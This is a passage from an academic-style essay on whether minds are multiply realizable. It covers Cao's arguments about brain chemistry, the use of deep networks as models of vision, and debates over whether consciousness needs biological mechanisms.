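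In a familiar thought experiment, Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and supposed that the person would go on talking as before. Cao's account makes this harder to believe, because each chip would have to detect and release the right chemicals, at the right speed, and change itself as a neuron does. A chip might instead simulate the molecules, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A chip might never be able to do this for a whole cell in the space and time available.

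Cao does not claim that flesh has some special power. The brain's pinkish-grey colour plays no part in its function, but perhaps nothing green can do everything the brain does. A green brain with the same functions would then be impossible, even though colour itself is irrelevant. Thagard (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, arguing that real information processing always needs energy and that the amount depends on the material.

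### Keeping the role and changing the carrier

Functionalists can reply that something else could take over each of these roles. Suppose a molecule builds up as neurons use energy and makes them less active. An engineer could replace it with a meter that measures energy use, wired to a circuit that reduces activity as energy use rises. A voltage would then play the role that the molecule played.

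Experiments show that such replacements can work on a small scale. Weiskopf describes one in which Szücs and colleagues (2000) replaced a neuron in a lobster's pyloric circuit with an electronic one and got the circuit to produce the same pattern of bursts. However, the circuit was outside the animal, and the match was in its electrical rhythm. The result is good evidence that the electronic neuron could fill one of the real neuron's roles, but not that it could fill the others, such as responding to the chemicals that alter the rhythm in a living lobster.

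The entanglement that Cao describes also makes it harder to replace jobs one at a time. Suppose a molecule supplies energy, carries a signal and affects blood flow. An engineer could replace it with three parts, one for each job, but in the brain a shortage of the molecule affects all three jobs together. To preserve this effect, the engineer has to connect the parts so that they fail together, and then do the same for every other molecule with several jobs. This gives us reason to expect the task to be very hard, though it doesn't prove it impossible.

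The functionalist could add that many of these connections may not matter. If every causal role in the brain counted, two people could hardly share a mental state, because their brains differ in many small ways. So we have to select the roles that matter for a given state. Chirimuuta, although a critic of standard functionalism, compares living functions to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. If the brain has stable patterns of this kind, a description of them could apply to systems with different parts. Cao thinks such descriptions would be valuable but doubts that they are likely to exist.

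Cao doubts that a whole mental life, including everything an animal thinks, feels and does outside the laboratory, is multiply realizable. Far fewer roles matter for a narrow ability under restricted conditions, such as naming objects in photographs. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about the multiple realization of such abilities, and counts some networks for vision, hearing and language as fairly successful alternative realizations. There is therefore much less dispute about the claims researchers usually make about networks than about the claim that a machine has a mind like ours.

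Even systems without nerve cells have some narrow abilities, such as anticipating rewards and avoiding stimuli they have learned to associate with harm, according to *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. But Polger and Shapiro deny that systems that behave alike must share the psychological function behind the behaviour, so these abilities may not meet their first criterion.

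### What implementation can teach us

McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that even if a function can exist in many materials, it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore both brains and networks. In their view, multiple realizability supports the claim that psychological categories are not physical categories, but not the claim that we can study the mind without studying what carries it out.

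Their example is chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn is not a physical property. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing more about them from the shape of the pieces. But for someone working out the rules by watching, it is very useful that the eight pieces in the front row look alike, because this suggests that they move alike. Cognitive scientists are like the person watching, so the brain's material gives them clues about a function even if that function could exist in another material.

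Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already describe, in which case psychologists could ignore it. McGrath and Russin reply that psychological theories are rarely complete. Even if a language model does build sentences from grammatical parts, researchers can still examine which grammatical operations it uses and whether it had to learn them.

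Bechtel and Mundale argued that if multiple realization were true, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since neuroscience is relevant, they concluded that multiple realization is false. McGrath and Russin reject the first premise, much as Aizawa did. They also doubt that describing the brain more coarsely can save the identity theory once networks are included. To say that a network and a person share a "prefrontal cortex", we would have to define that area purely by what it does. The area would then be multiply realizable, which is what Putnam and Fodor wanted to show.

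McGrath and Russin call current networks the most plausible examples so far of artificial systems that realize human psychological capacities. Part of their evidence is that networks predict brain activity well. For reasons given in earlier sections, this is weak support. They acknowledge that showing that a particular network realizes such a capacity would take much more detailed work. Their argument about method doesn't depend on showing this, because a network can suggest hypotheses about the mind even if it turns out to work differently from the mind.

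### How abstract can a mechanistic model be?

A model of a brain mechanism has to leave out some detail, since a complete copy would be another brain. Cao and Yamins, in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 1* (2024), propose two limits on what it can leave out. First, the model must be detailed enough to run, taking an input such as an image and producing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A diagram with a box labelled "recognise object" does not meet this requirement. Second, researchers should map the model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one brain onto another, which is the idea behind the inter-animal transform class.

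Mapping models in this way gives a principled reason to ignore many physical details, but it doesn't identify all the irrelevant ones. A feature can be common to all human brains, such as their use of ATP or their much the same colour, without contributing to a given ability. Researchers still need to change the feature, or find cases where it varies, to learn whether the ability depends on it.

Cao defends networks as models of mechanisms while doubting that minds are multiply realizable. These positions are compatible because a model of how the brain recognises objects can be accurate about one part of the brain's organisation without reproducing everything else that the same cells do. Similarly, a good model of the heart's pumping can ignore the hormones that the heart releases.

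In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues offer guidelines for judging deep neural networks (DNNs), which have several layers between input and output, as models of the visual system. They think the question in their title is badly posed because people who disagree about it often have different things in mind. Some want a detailed account of causes, while others want insight into how the system is organised. They may also want to explain different abilities, such as naming objects and judging them to be similar, which may need different models.

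Their most useful guideline here is to specify which features of a model we attribute to the brain. Nobody thinks a brain area has as many neurons as a layer has units. A researcher may claim that the visual system has a hierarchy of stages like the network's, without claiming that it learns by the same rule or lacks feedback. Only the claim about the hierarchy is then open to criticism. Sexton and Love found that activity from early visual areas worked best in late layers, which counts against matching layers to areas in order, but not against everything else the network might explain.

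The same guideline applies to wiring and energy. If a researcher claims only that a network and a person extract the same features from a photograph, a difference in wiring length doesn't count against the claim. If the researcher claims that the network explains why face patches form, or which abilities a stroke will damage together, the positions of its units are part of the explanation. If the claim is that the network sees as a hungry animal does, something in the network has to do what leptin and the weaker currents do in the animal, though it may not need to be a hormone or use any ATP.

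Researchers could abuse this freedom by dropping a claim whenever the evidence goes against it, leaving a model that might be accurate but describes almost nothing about the brain. Colaço and colleagues also stress that a model may explain part of a phenomenon without explaining all of it, so the question of whether a model explains vision rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

### Conscious experience

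Showing that a system has conscious experience may take more than showing that it performs a function. For a function, it is enough to show that the system's parts do the right things. But a system might do everything that a person in pain does, by the same steps, and it would still be an open question whether it feels anything. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Ned Block separates a causal role from the mechanism that fills it, and argues that consciousness might depend on the mechanism as well. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, goes further and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If either is right, metabolism could matter to experience even where it makes no difference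 to a function such as recognising objects. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a theory that requires a certain physical process for consciousness still allows different systems to be conscious, provided they have that process.
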